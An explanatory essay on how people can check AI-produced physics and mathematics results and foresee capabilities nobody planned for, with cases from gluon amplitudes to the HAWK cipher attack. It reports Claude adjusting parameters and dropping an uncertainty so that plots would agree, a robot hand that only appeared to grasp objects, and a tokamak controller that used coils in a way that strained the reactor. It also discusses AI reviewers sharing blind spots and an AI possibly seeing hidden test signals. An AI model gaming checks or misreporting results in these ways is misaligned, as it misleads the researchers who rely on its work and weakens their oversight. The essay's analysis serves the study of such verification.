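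GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a simple formula for any number of gluons. Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that an unreleased OpenAI model then proved it in 12 hours, and that the physicists spent a week breaking down the solution and checking it by hand. They could check the formula against a recursion relation, used by physicists since the 1980s, that builds the amplitude for each number of gluons from the amplitudes for fewer. This method is laborious but reliable, and someone can use it without knowing how the model arrived at its formula.

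That check is about as strong as theoretical physics offers, but it involved no experiment. The physicists confirmed a consequence of a theory they already had. No collider can produce the special alignments, because they require complex-valued momenta or a space-time with two dimensions of time.

The same kind of check works for much larger calculations. *Some HEP-TH News*, also by Woit, describes how Claude calculated a six-particle amplitude to nine loops, where each loop adds a finer quantum correction. Claude worked in a simplified relative of the theory of the strong force, and the computing cost $1,000 to $2,000. The physicist Lance Dixon already had techniques that could validate the result.

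Matthew Schwartz's experiment in December 2025 shows how much work checking takes when no such standard covers the whole answer. Schwartz guided Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation about the shape of the debris from electron–positron collisions. The task was to repair the prediction at one point in the distribution of shapes where the usual approximations give nonsense. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself and gave Claude only text instructions.

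By the third day there was a professional-looking 20-page draft. When Schwartz read it closely, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots agree. For one plot, it had dropped a source of uncertainty that seemed too large and then smoothed the curve. Worse, every later result depended on a formula that was wrong because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz missed the error at first and took hours to confirm it. Claude fixed it after a short instruction.

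He also had GPT and Gemini check the details. When all three models agreed, the result was usually right, but he found a few places where all three had missed the same terms. Standard tests in the field caught more errors. One test changes an arbitrary reference scale in the calculation, which should not affect the physical answer beyond small errors from the approximation. Claude could run each test in about five minutes but didn't know which ones to run.

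The final paper took two weeks, and Schwartz estimates that he would have needed three to five months alone. It contains a new theorem and predictions that experiments can test. Models have improved a great deal since then, and GPT-6 Astra has exposed errors in experts' answers. But Schwartz's method of checking depended on someone who could have done the calculation, and no such person would exist for a theory beyond human grasp.

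*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, November 2026) proposes a quantum theory of gravity in space without matter. There was no agreed standard for checking it. Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, developed several of the calculations and proofs with GPT-6 Astra over many months. The model processed about 400 million tokens, or fragments of text.

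The theory starts with a region called a causal diamond, which contains everything that light could reach from one event and still get from there to a later event. Chandrasekaran describes the region by gravitational data on its boundary, solves some of Einstein's equations there and turns the remaining quantities into quantum ones. One result is a finite amplitude for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Expanding the same calculation in powers of G, the strength of gravity, gives infinity. A much simpler integral shows how both can happen:

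∫₁^∞ dx / [x(1 + Gx)] = ln(1 + 1/G)

This is finite for any positive G. But expanding 1/(1 + Gx) as 1 − Gx + G²x² − … before integrating gives ∫dx/x as the first term, which is infinite. So the finite answer is not suspicious in itself.

Chandrasekaran also recovers the standard formula for black hole entropy and a small correction to it that another physicist, Ashoke Sen, had calculated by a different method. The agreement is a fair test of the algebra, but it tests the theory only weakly because the correction depends only on low-energy physics. Any theory that reduces to general relativity at low energies should give the same correction.

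Oppenheim (2026), in *Has AI come for quantum gravity?*, argues that the paper doesn't come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. He suggests three quick tests for any candidate:

- It should give the right black hole entropy by counting microscopic states. According to Oppenheim, the paper uses an older indirect argument instead, and its proof that the number of states is finite assumes what it sets out to show.
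- It should have the central symmetry of general relativity, under which the choice of coordinates makes no physical difference. He says the paper imposes this as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies the axioms.
- It should turn into general relativity in the classical limit. He finds that the argument for this relies on an operator that Chandrasekaran never constructs.

Oppenheim then asked a group of Claude agents to list the known obstacles to this approach and check the paper against each. They listed 21 and judged that the paper solves one, avoids seven, gets past six by assumption and doesn't mention the other seven. He knows the obstacles well enough to trust the overall verdict but has not checked every detail of the agents' work. One company's model therefore did much of the derivation and another company's did much of the refereeing, with a physicist on each side vouching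 for the result.

Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that Oppenheim supports a rival theory, but also that the paper calls one of its steps heuristic and predicts nothing measurable for now. In Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki" odnaleziony*, the astrophysicist Hontas Farmer complains that the paper has no testable hypotheses, while the physicist Nirmalya Kajuri is impressed by an amount of work that would once have taken years.

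Woit thinks people shouldn't spend time on Chandrasekaran's paper. He writes that when an AI-generated mathematics paper comes with a Lean proof of something new and important, readers know it contains something worthwhile. Physics papers have no such guarantee, and language models are very good at producing text that only looks valuable. This is a reasonable way to decide what to read, but it isn't evidence that the paper is wrong. Oppenheim's objections are more useful because they are specific enough for another physicist to confirm or refute. Even if Chandrasekaran answered all of them, the theory would still be only one of the candidates that no experiment has tested.

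Chandrasekaran also sees limits to automatic checking. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) quotes him as saying that deciding whether a result is legitimate or relevant requires human judgement.

### Testing predictions without reading the theory

A theory that predicts measurements is easier to test than one that doesn't, even if only the second can be understood. Before an experiment, the theory's owners can deposit its predictions with someone else, or publish a digital fingerprint of them so that anyone can later confirm that nobody changed them. If each prediction had an independent one-in-ten chance of coming true by luck, the chance of six successes in a row would be one in a million.

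A long run of successes is weaker evidence about the next case than it seems. If a theory fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds roughly 3/n. If a theory passes all of 1,000 tests, people can therefore be fairly confident that it fails less than 0.3 percent of the time, but only in cases like those they tested. The weather network trained without strong cyclones forecast ordinary days well but failed on the worst storms. The most valuable tests are in conditions where the new theory's predictions differ most from those of the old ones, if an instrument can reach those conditions.

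Repeating a measurement on a separate instrument guards against faults in the first one, even when no one has a theory to explain the result. In 2011 physicists at the OPERA detector in Italy found neutrinos arriving from CERN about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would have. They later traced most of the effect to a badly connected optical cable, and a neighbouring detector, ICARUS, timed the neutrinos at the speed of light.

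To repeat an analysis that uses a neural network, physicists need the data and the code. Malone points out that they may also need the network's design, the conditions of its training and the computing environment, since all of these can affect the result.

Physicists can also secretly add a false signal to test whether an analysis would detect a real one. In September 2010, a few members of the LIGO and Virgo teams moved their detectors' mirrors to imitate a gravitational wave from two merging objects. Their colleagues spotted the signal within minutes, studied it for months and drafted a paper. They learned it was artificial only when the team opened a sealed envelope in March 2011. With many such signals, physicists can measure how often the analysis works. If it finds 90 of 100 hidden signals, its success rate is about 90 percent, give or take three percentage points.

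### Where these tests fail

On 14 February 1982, a superconducting loop in Blas Cabrera's laboratory at Stanford registered a jump in current of just the size a magnetic monopole would cause. A monopole would be a particle with a single magnetic pole, and finding one would be a major discovery. Physicists have searched with larger detectors ever since but have not found one. Nobody can say for certain what happened in Cabrera's loop, because it happened once and only one instrument recorded it.

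An event that can't be repeated is easier to check when several instruments record it. In 1987, three detectors far apart from one another caught about two dozen neutrinos from the same exploding star, and few physicists doubt where they came from. If an AI system announced a discovery based on a single flash recorded by one telescope, people would have no other record to compare it with.

Some instruments have no equivalent. The ATLAS and CMS teams can check each other's results because they built their detectors separately and with different technology, but both detectors depend on beams from the LHC, and no other collider reaches its energies.

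Hidden signals have a different weakness. People can only simulate phenomena they can imagine, so an analysis that finds every simulated merger may still miss something no one has thought of. The signal also has to stay hidden, and an AI system that could read every data channel at LIGO might see the command that moved the mirrors to create it.

A finding is hardest to check when a single AI system selects the data, analyses them and reviews the result. Suppose each reviewer misses one error in ten. If three reviewers err independently, all three will miss a given error only one time in a thousand. If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, all three could miss it one time in ten. Review by AI agents has some value, since they have caught serious errors in collider analyses, but Schwartz's experience shows that even models from three companies can share a mistake.

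This problem is worse when the system also chooses which data to keep, because reviewers can't find evidence against its theory that it has discarded. Keeping a random sample of all the data helps only with common phenomena, since a million random collisions would probably include no example of something that happens once in a billion. Particle physicists now rely on large review committees, which Caterina Doglioni, a physicist on ATLAS, tells Malone "check basically everything that goes on". The equivalent for an AI-run experiment would be to have people, or an unrelated system, control the random sample, the sealed predictions and the hidden signals.

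### Asking a stronger prover random questions

Someone has to calculate a prediction before anyone can compare it with a measurement. If only the AI system can do the calculation, people also need to know that its result follows from its theory. Computer scientists developed a method for such cases in the 1980s. In an *interactive proof*, a checker with little computing power asks random questions of a far more powerful prover, which may give false answers.

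Here is a small example. Suppose that a theory's prediction is the sum of a function over every combination of settings, each of which can be 0 or 1. With two settings, x and y, let the function be

g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy

Its four values are 1, 2, 3 and 7, so the sum is 13. A checker can confirm this without adding them up:

1. The prover claims that the sum is 13.
2. The checker asks for g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) as a formula in x. The prover sends 3 + 7x. Setting x to 0 and then 1 gives 3 and 10, which add up to 13, as claimed.
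3. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for x, say 40. The prover's formula gives 283.
4. The checker asks for g(40, y) as a formula in y. The prover sends 81 + 121y. Setting y to 0 and then 1 gives 81 and 202, which add up to 283.
5. The checker picks a random y, say 7. The formula gives 928. The checker calculates g(40, 7) directly and also gets 928.

Suppose the prover claims the sum is 15. It can't send 3 + 7x, because the checker would get 13, so it has to send a false formula, such as 4 + 7x. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so at a random x the false formula will almost certainly give a wrong value. The prover then has to send another false formula in step 4 to support that value. In step 5 the checker compares this second formula with the true value of g at a random y, and the two can agree for at most one y. The checker therefore accepts the false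 sum with a probability of at most 2 in 101.

With two settings, adding up the four numbers would have been quicker. With 300 settings, the sum has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ terms, but the checker needs only 300 rounds and one calculation of g. If g is a straight line in each setting, as here, and the checker picks from a billion random numbers, a false sum has less than one chance in three million of passing. In practice, computer scientists use remainders after division by a large prime to stop the numbers growing. The checker learns that the sum is right without following how the prover found it.

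Dorit Aharonov and Umesh Vazirani applied this idea to physics in *Is Quantum Mechanics Falsifiable?* (2012). Physicists usually test a theory by calculating what it predicts and comparing that with what they observe. For hundreds of interacting quantum particles, the calculation can be far too long for any ordinary computer, so it seemed that nobody could test quantum mechanics this way for such systems. Aharonov and Vazirani propose treating the quantum system as the prover. The experimenter makes random measurements, which serve as the questions, and checks whether the results fit together as quantum mechanics requires.

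Factoring is the simplest case. A large enough quantum computer could split a number thousands of digits long into its prime factors. Physicists couldn't predict the factors, but they could check them by multiplying them together. More general tests of a quantum computer's output at first required the experimenter to have a small, trusted quantum device. In 2018 Urmila Mahadev showed that an ordinary computer is enough, assuming that a certain problem in cryptography is too hard even for quantum computers.

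People could test an AI system's theory even if they could neither understand it nor use it for calculations. An interactive proof would show that a prediction follows from the theory, and an experiment would show whether the prediction is correct. They would need the theory as an exact mathematical rule, a prover able to do the enormous amount of computation required, and a prediction about something they know how to measure. An interactive experiment also needs a system that people can prepare and test many times, which is possible with a quantum computer but not with a supernova.

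### Whether a checked result is enough

Physicists who rank reproducibility above interpretability, as David Sutherland does, could accept a theory as science if it passed these tests. They already accept long computer simulations that no one has followed step by step. Sutherland still expects a person to steer the AI system and provide a "sanity check", much as a senior researcher does for a doctoral student.

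On 11 September 2026, ten weeks before the Riemann proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding, and that AI companies harm mathematics by using famous problems as benchmarks.

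The medallists' argument about proxies is a good one. In the past, solving a famous problem nearly always required understanding something new, so counting solved problems was a fair way to measure progress. With the Riemann proof, the solution came first, and people are still trying to understand it. Even so, the checked theorem is useful, because everyone can now use the bound on the primes and mathematicians have a correct proof to study. A separate group, the Association for Human Mathematics, also protested against presenting such work as progress in the discipline. ENTER.CO reports that other researchers dismissed its protest as professional self-protection.

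The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. The institute's rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance among mathematicians, according to unwire.hk. A computer check doesn't replace any of these requirements.

Relying on a result that no one understands is riskier in physics than in mathematics. The bound on the primes holds for every number above 2,657, including numbers too large for anyone to check, and it would hold even if everyone forgot the proof. A physical theory can stop working at some speed, energy or distance, even if the existing data give no sign of it. Physicists know that Newton's gravity fails near a black hole because they understand the theory that replaced it. If they had tested a theory but didn't understand it, they would know where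 it had worked but would have to guess whether it worked anywhere else.

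## Whether new understanding brings capabilities no one foresees

A theory that people can test but not understand could still be useful for building things. New knowledge of nature has often led to new machines, and people's understanding of such machines could fall short in three ways. They might not foresee that a machine was possible. They might see the full plans but not recognise what the machine would do. Or they might watch it run but be unable to check how it would behave in other conditions.

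One of these failures can occur without the others. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) points out that anyone who could predict every move of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could play at least as well as it does. Most people therefore can't predict all its moves, but they can recognise checkmate, and even a novice knows that a chess program won't upset the board. Yudkowsky adds that a system can be unpredictable without being clever if it searches among possibilities that people find hard to explore.

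### The air conditioner

*Strong uncontainability*, a companion page to Yudkowsky's, argues that someone in the tenth century who wanted a cooler house could never have thought of air conditioning. They might have thought of moving somewhere colder or running a stream through the living room. Even with an exact blueprint of an air conditioner, they would have had no reason to expect cold air from it, because they didn't know how pressure affects temperature or how electricity can drive a motor.

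The missing physics is short. If air gains or loses no heat while its pressure changes, it follows the rule

T₂ = T₁ × (p₂ / p₁)^(2/7)

where T is the temperature above absolute zero and p is the pressure. Air at 27 °C heats up to about 137 °C when a pump squeezes it to three times its pressure. Suppose it then cools back to 27 °C outdoors and expands to its original pressure while pushing a piston. It ends up at about −54 °C. Home units use a fluid that evaporates and condenses, which moves more heat, but they also get rid of the heat while the pressure is high. Someone who didn't know this would see a plan for a pump and some tubes, and might reasonably expect the pump to warm the room.

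The example shows that people can hold complete plans for a capability without knowing what they have. People in the tenth century would not have known because they lacked a few facts, not because they lacked intelligence. Human brains have hardly changed in a thousand years.

But the example assumes, as Yudkowsky's version states, that nobody explains the device or switches it on. A minute of cold air would convince anyone that it works, and a patient teacher could probably explain the rule about pressure in an afternoon. The example therefore illustrates ignorance and doesn't support the idea that some physics is beyond human understanding. *Strong uncontainability* treats as a separate, open question whether a superintelligence would have powers that nobody could explain to us even after we had seen them.

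It also assumes that present-day physics has gaps as useful as the one about gases. *Strong uncontainability* supports this by asking why ours should be the first generation to know the true laws of the Universe. This is a fair question, but modern physics has a theory that agrees with experiment to one part in a trillion, which nobody had in the tenth century.

### Circuits that used more than their wiring

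Search programs have already exploited physical effects that their designers had not accounted for. *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes the best-known case. Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, wanted a circuit that could tell a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone. The search could use 100 cells in one corner of a field-programmable gate array, the type of reconfigurable chip in the CMS trigger, but no clock or other timing component. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts about 100,000 nanoseconds. Many people thought the task was impossible.

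A string of 1,800 bits set what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours, which allows about 10⁵⁴² different circuits. The program started with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the real chip, played it five bursts of each tone and, apart from a small correction, scored it by

score = |average output for 1 kHz − average output for 10 kHz|

The program kept the best string unchanged and made the other 49 by recombining good strings and flipping two or three bits in each. Every test took five seconds. After two to three weeks and 5,000 rounds, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts when the tone changed.

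Thompson then fixed cells at constant values to see which ones mattered. Only 32 did, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Fixing one of them severely damaged performance, even though no other cell received its result. Thompson suggested that these cells influenced their neighbours through the shared power supply or electromagnetic fields. Chip designers try to keep such influences small. They also intend each cell to act as a logic gate, which outputs a 0 or a 1. Physically, though, a gate is a group of amplifiers, and the search had found a way to use it as a group of amplifiers.

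None of this required new physics or an intelligent designer, since the program contained no knowledge of electronics. Anyone could see on an oscilloscope that the circuit worked, but it was hard to say where else it would work. It worked perfectly within about five degrees of the temperature at which it had evolved, but made mistakes when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. In a different region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7 percent. Neither a simulation of the circuit nor a copy built from separate chips ever worked.

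Later measurements showed that the circuit goes completely quiet during a high input pulse, yet within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending, its output reflects how long the pulse lasted. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), suggest that the timing may come from stray capacitance, the unintended storage of small amounts of charge by neighbouring conductors.

Paul Layzell tried to evolve a 25-kilohertz oscillator, a circuit that produces its own steady rhythm, from ten transistors and a board of electronic switches. Engineers normally set the rhythm with a capacitor, but Layzell provided none. Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators. Some other circuits also scored well, but their output was weak and unsteady. They were picking up radio signals from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them, using the board's printed tracks as an aerial. They could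 score well because the scoring rewarded any strong output, even noise, to get the search started, and sampled each circuit for only two milliseconds.

The radio is easier to explain than the oscillators that worked as Layzell wanted. Bird and Layzell could not establish exactly how those oscillators work. When they swapped the transistors for nominally identical ones, the frequency changed by as much as 30 percent. Some of the oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

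### Surprises at a fusion reactor and in a simulator

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 cases in which AI systems surprised the people who built them. In one, researchers from Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center trained a network by trial and error to control the magnets of a tokamak, a fusion reactor that holds hot plasma in a ring with magnetic fields. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which plasma physicists who had spent years perfecting their own controllers hadn't thought possible.

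The network had done it partly with coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team not to use it again. The team took those coils out of the network's control and retrained it successfully. People had not foreseen the strategy, but they could judge its danger because they understood the reactor's structure, which had been left out of the training. If the strain had come from an effect nobody knew about, they might not have noticed the danger until the reactor broke.

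The other case happened in a simulation. In 2014 Mario Krenn, whose programs later designed gravitational-wave detectors, was using a program to search for ways to entangle four photons. It could use two crystals, each of which produces a pair of photons entangled in three possible states. Krenn assumed that the combined entanglement could have at most nine dimensions, three times three, but the simulator did not impose that limit. A week later, the program had found a way to reach ten. The extra dimension came from overlapping the photons' paths, the method that the Nanjing experiment later used. Krenn needed several days of discussion with Anton Zeilinger to trace it to Mandel's work of 1991.

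Checking can also fail simply because people can't see enough of what they are judging, even when they understand it. In another case that Dharna and colleagues describe, people watched short videos, each showing a single view, and judged whether a robot hand had grasped an object. Training on their judgments produced a hand that moved between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to hold the object. The researchers solved the problem by adding visual cues to help people judge depth.

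### What the known laws leave open

All these surprises came from known physics. Sean Carroll, a physicist and philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, has argued since 2010 that people know the laws underlying everyday matter completely. If that is right, new fundamental physics would hardly affect technology at any energy people can reach.

Carroll's argument depends on a feature of quantum field theory called crossing symmetry. If an unknown particle, X, can affect ordinary matter by passing between two electrons, then an electron and its antiparticle can also annihilate and produce X. Physicists have collided electrons with their antiparticles, and protons with protons, for decades without finding such a particle. Any such particle must therefore be too heavy for those collisions to have produced, or interact too feebly with ordinary matter for physicists to have noticed it.

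If X is heavy, its effect on an atom is tiny. Compared with the electric force, it is roughly

(q / M)²

where M is the mass of X and q is the typical momentum of the atom's electrons, both in units of energy, and X interacts about as strongly as light does. In hydrogen, q is about 4,000 electronvolts. If M is a trillion electronvolts, which is within the LHC's range, the ratio is less than two parts in 10¹⁷. That is far too small to change how a battery or a muscle works. If X is light but feeble, it would be about as useful as the neutrino, trillions of which pass through everyone each second without doing anything.

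The argument doesn't cover dark matter, black holes or the first moments of the Universe, and Carroll doesn't claim it does. It may also have an exception on Earth. Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles far too heavy for any collider to make. In some of these theories, a monopole left over from the early Universe would cause any proton it hit to decay, releasing roughly a thousand times as much energy per gram as splitting uranium. No one has found such a monopole, but finding one would matter a great deal to engineers, even though colliders could never produce it.

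Those who reply to Carroll usually accept his argument about particles but expect surprises elsewhere. Engineers usually work with materials, plasmas and living cells rather than directly with fundamental laws. The behaviour of these systems follows from known laws, but nobody can calculate it in full. In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, discovered that a copper-based ceramic loses all electrical resistance at about 35 degrees above absolute zero. Within a year, other physicists had found a related material that does so at 93 degrees, warm enough to cool with liquid nitrogen. The effect involves only electrons, nuclei and the electric forces between them, and physicists had known the equations for sixty years. Yet they had not predicted it, and they still don't agree on its cause.

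A small protein is a chain of about 100 amino acids, each one of 20 kinds, so there are about 10¹³⁰ possible chains. Evolution can have produced only a tiny fraction of them. An AI system that could work out what unfamiliar proteins or materials do would gain abilities that nobody had foreseen, and Carroll's argument would not help predict them.

Known laws are more useful for ruling things out. *Strong uncontainability* gives the example of turning lead into gold with ordinary chemicals. Chemical reactions rearrange electrons and leave nuclei alone, so even an arbitrarily intelligent system shouldn't be able to do it. The page also mentions the absence of visitors from other stars as weak evidence against easy faster-than-light travel. People can therefore say with some confidence that an AI system will never do certain things, although they can't list everything it might do.

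### The attack on HAWK

A discovery can be a big surprise without involving any new basic principles. In July 2026, AI helped uncover a weakness in HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Such schemes prove that a message is authentic. HAWK's designers included Leo Ducas and other researchers at Leiden and at a research institute in Amsterdam, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). The scheme was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

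Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced that researchers using Claude Mythos Preview had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of keys in the cryptographic scheme HAWK. Key strength is measured in bits, each of which doubles an attacker's work, so halving it reduces that work to roughly its square root. The research took about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI Finds New Weaknesses in Cryptographic Algorithms, Anthropic Says* (2026). People mainly managed the project and verified the computations, and contributed little cryptographic expertise. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and no system in use depended on it.

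Claude had no secret information or instruments. HAWK's definition was public, and the weakness follows from it mathematically, so any reviewer could in principle have found it. The models didn't foresee their own abilities either. Anthropic also used Claude to attack a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, and published some of the researchers' prompts. Willison (2026) quotes one in which a researcher complains that "the models tend to think it is impossible to solve so they don't try".

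There are reasons not to make too much of this. Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) considers the HAWK and AES results very different in quality, so one impressive attack doesn't mean that Claude can produce them at will. The Quantum Insider notes that reviewers expect to find weaknesses in candidate schemes. Researchers had already broken an earlier candidate in about an hour on a laptop. This was almost certainly SIKE, which two mathematicians at Leuven broke in 2022 using a theorem from 1997, so people can also produce this kind of surprise from old mathematics.

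People didn't foresee the attack on HAWK, but once they saw it they recognised what it was and could verify it by computation. Standards bodies run long public reviews because somebody may find an attack they can't predict. The review worked here because the company that found the weakness published it. Someone who wanted to forge signatures and found the weakness after banks or governments had adopted HAWK would have kept it secret.

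### From Rutherford's moonshine to a reactor

The attack on HAWK was developed and tested entirely on computers. A physical technology takes more steps. Someone has to turn a theory into a design, obtain the right materials, manufacture the parts and test the result, and people outside the project might notice at any of these stages. For the first nuclear reactor, the process took nine years.

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was talking "moonshine". This was a sensible judgement of the method physicists then used. They fired particles at nuclei, nearly all of which missed, and spent far more energy than the few hits released. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon thought of a way around the problem.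 If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron gave out two, each of those could trigger another nucleus. With k new neutrons for each old one, a single neutron would lead after n generations to

kⁿ neutrons

which grows without limit if k is greater than 1. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 without knowing which element would work. So the leading expert failed to foresee nuclear power, but someone else foresaw it almost at once.

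Physicists then produced the effect without recognising it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split its nuclei, but thought it had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that the nuclei might have broken into large pieces, but hardly anyone pursued the idea. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann identified one of the products as barium, which is little more than half as heavy as uranium, and Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained it as the splitting of the nucleus. By the spring of 1939, several groups had shown that each split releases extra neutrons, so any nuclear physicist could see that a chain reaction might be possible.

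Finding suitable materials took much of the next three years. Fermi and Szilard's planned reactor needed graphite to slow neutrons, but commercial graphite contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons. German physicists measured impure graphite, concluded that graphite wouldn't work and relied on scarce heavy water instead. Szilard pressed American suppliers to make purer graphite. On 2 December 1942 Fermi's team started the reactor in Chicago, with more than 300 tonnes of graphite and about 40 tonnes of uranium and uranium oxide. It reached a k of about 1.0006, so the reaction needed more than a thousand generations to double. The team had counted neutrons as the pile grew and predicted when it would become self-sustaining. They could safely run it under the stands of a sports field because they understood it well enough to predict its behaviour, which nobody could do for Thompson's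 circuit.

Outsiders had several chances to notice the work on nuclear fission. Until 1940 they could read about it in journals. American physicists then stopped publishing on fission, and in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov inferred from their silence that there was a secret weapons project and wrote to Stalin. The companies that supplied the graphite and uranium knew about the orders, though few of their employees could have guessed what the material was for. Most people learned of the project in August 1945, when the United States used two atomic bombs on Japan.

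An AI system could now complete the theory and the design in a data centre without publishing papers or leaving a noticeable gap in the literature. Outsiders would be more likely to notice when it needed a furnace, a tonne of an unusual material or time on an instrument. But a closed-loop laboratory that makes and tests its own samples puts several of these stages in one building, so most of the evidence would be in its logs. Somebody has to read those logs and recognise what they mean. A clerk who approved an order for very pure graphite in 1940 saw the evidence but could not have known what it meant.

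The air conditioner in *Strong uncontainability* would have met the same obstacles. The tenth century had no electric motors and no way to make a gas-tight compressor. Building one would first have required building much of an industry, which would have given people nearby years to notice the work and ask about its purpose. People would have the least warning of capabilities that need nothing new except information, such as an attack on a cipher or a new way to use existing equipment.

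### What instruments add to computation

Bird and Layzell argue that no simulation could in practice have produced their radio. A programmer has to decide in advance which signals can reach a simulated circuit, and nobody would have thought to include the radio waves from a computer on the next desk. A search on real hardware can use anything that affects the hardware. They compare their radio with a device that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, which grew metal threads in a dish of iron solution. Pask gave the device more current whenever it responded as desired, and in about half a day it could distinguish a tone of 50 hertz from one of 100, although nobody had designed it to sense sound.

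This supports treating instrument access as important, but computation alone can achieve a lot when people know the rules completely. Claude's attack on HAWK needed only mathematics, while Krenn's ten-dimensional state and the AI-designed detectors needed only simulators of known physics.

Some systems fall between these cases because people know their laws but can't reliably work out their behaviour. *Air Conditioner Test Results & Discussion* reports a modest example. Two people who understood the physics predicted how much better a portable air conditioner would perform with two hoses than with one. One expected an improvement of about 100 percent, and the other 33 to 43 percent. They measured an improvement of 10 percent with the fan on low and 19 percent on high. Putting the measured temperatures into the second person's formula made the prediction worse, at 75 to 180 percent. Both still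 needed measurements to learn how much the second hose helped. A better reasoner might have spotted what the formula left out, but a simple test was enough to show that something was missing.

Measurements take time, however. Thompson's search ran about 250,000 tests, which was possible because each took five seconds. At one test a day, a typical pace for something that has to grow, cure or wear out, the same search would take nearly 700 years. An AI system that reasons about its results could need far fewer tests than a program that flips bits at random, and more intelligence would help most by reducing that number. Instrument access should therefore bring the most surprises where tests are quick and the apparatus contains many interactions that nobody has modelled, as in electronics, optics and plasma control.

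Results found this way also tend to depend on the apparatus that produced them. Thompson's remedy was to test every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages, so that only circuits that worked on all of them would score well. A circuit that passed would be safer to use, though not necessarily easier to explain. Bird and Layzell considered restricting the search to parts and signals that people understand, which would make the circuits easier to follow but give up the chance of finding anything like the radio.
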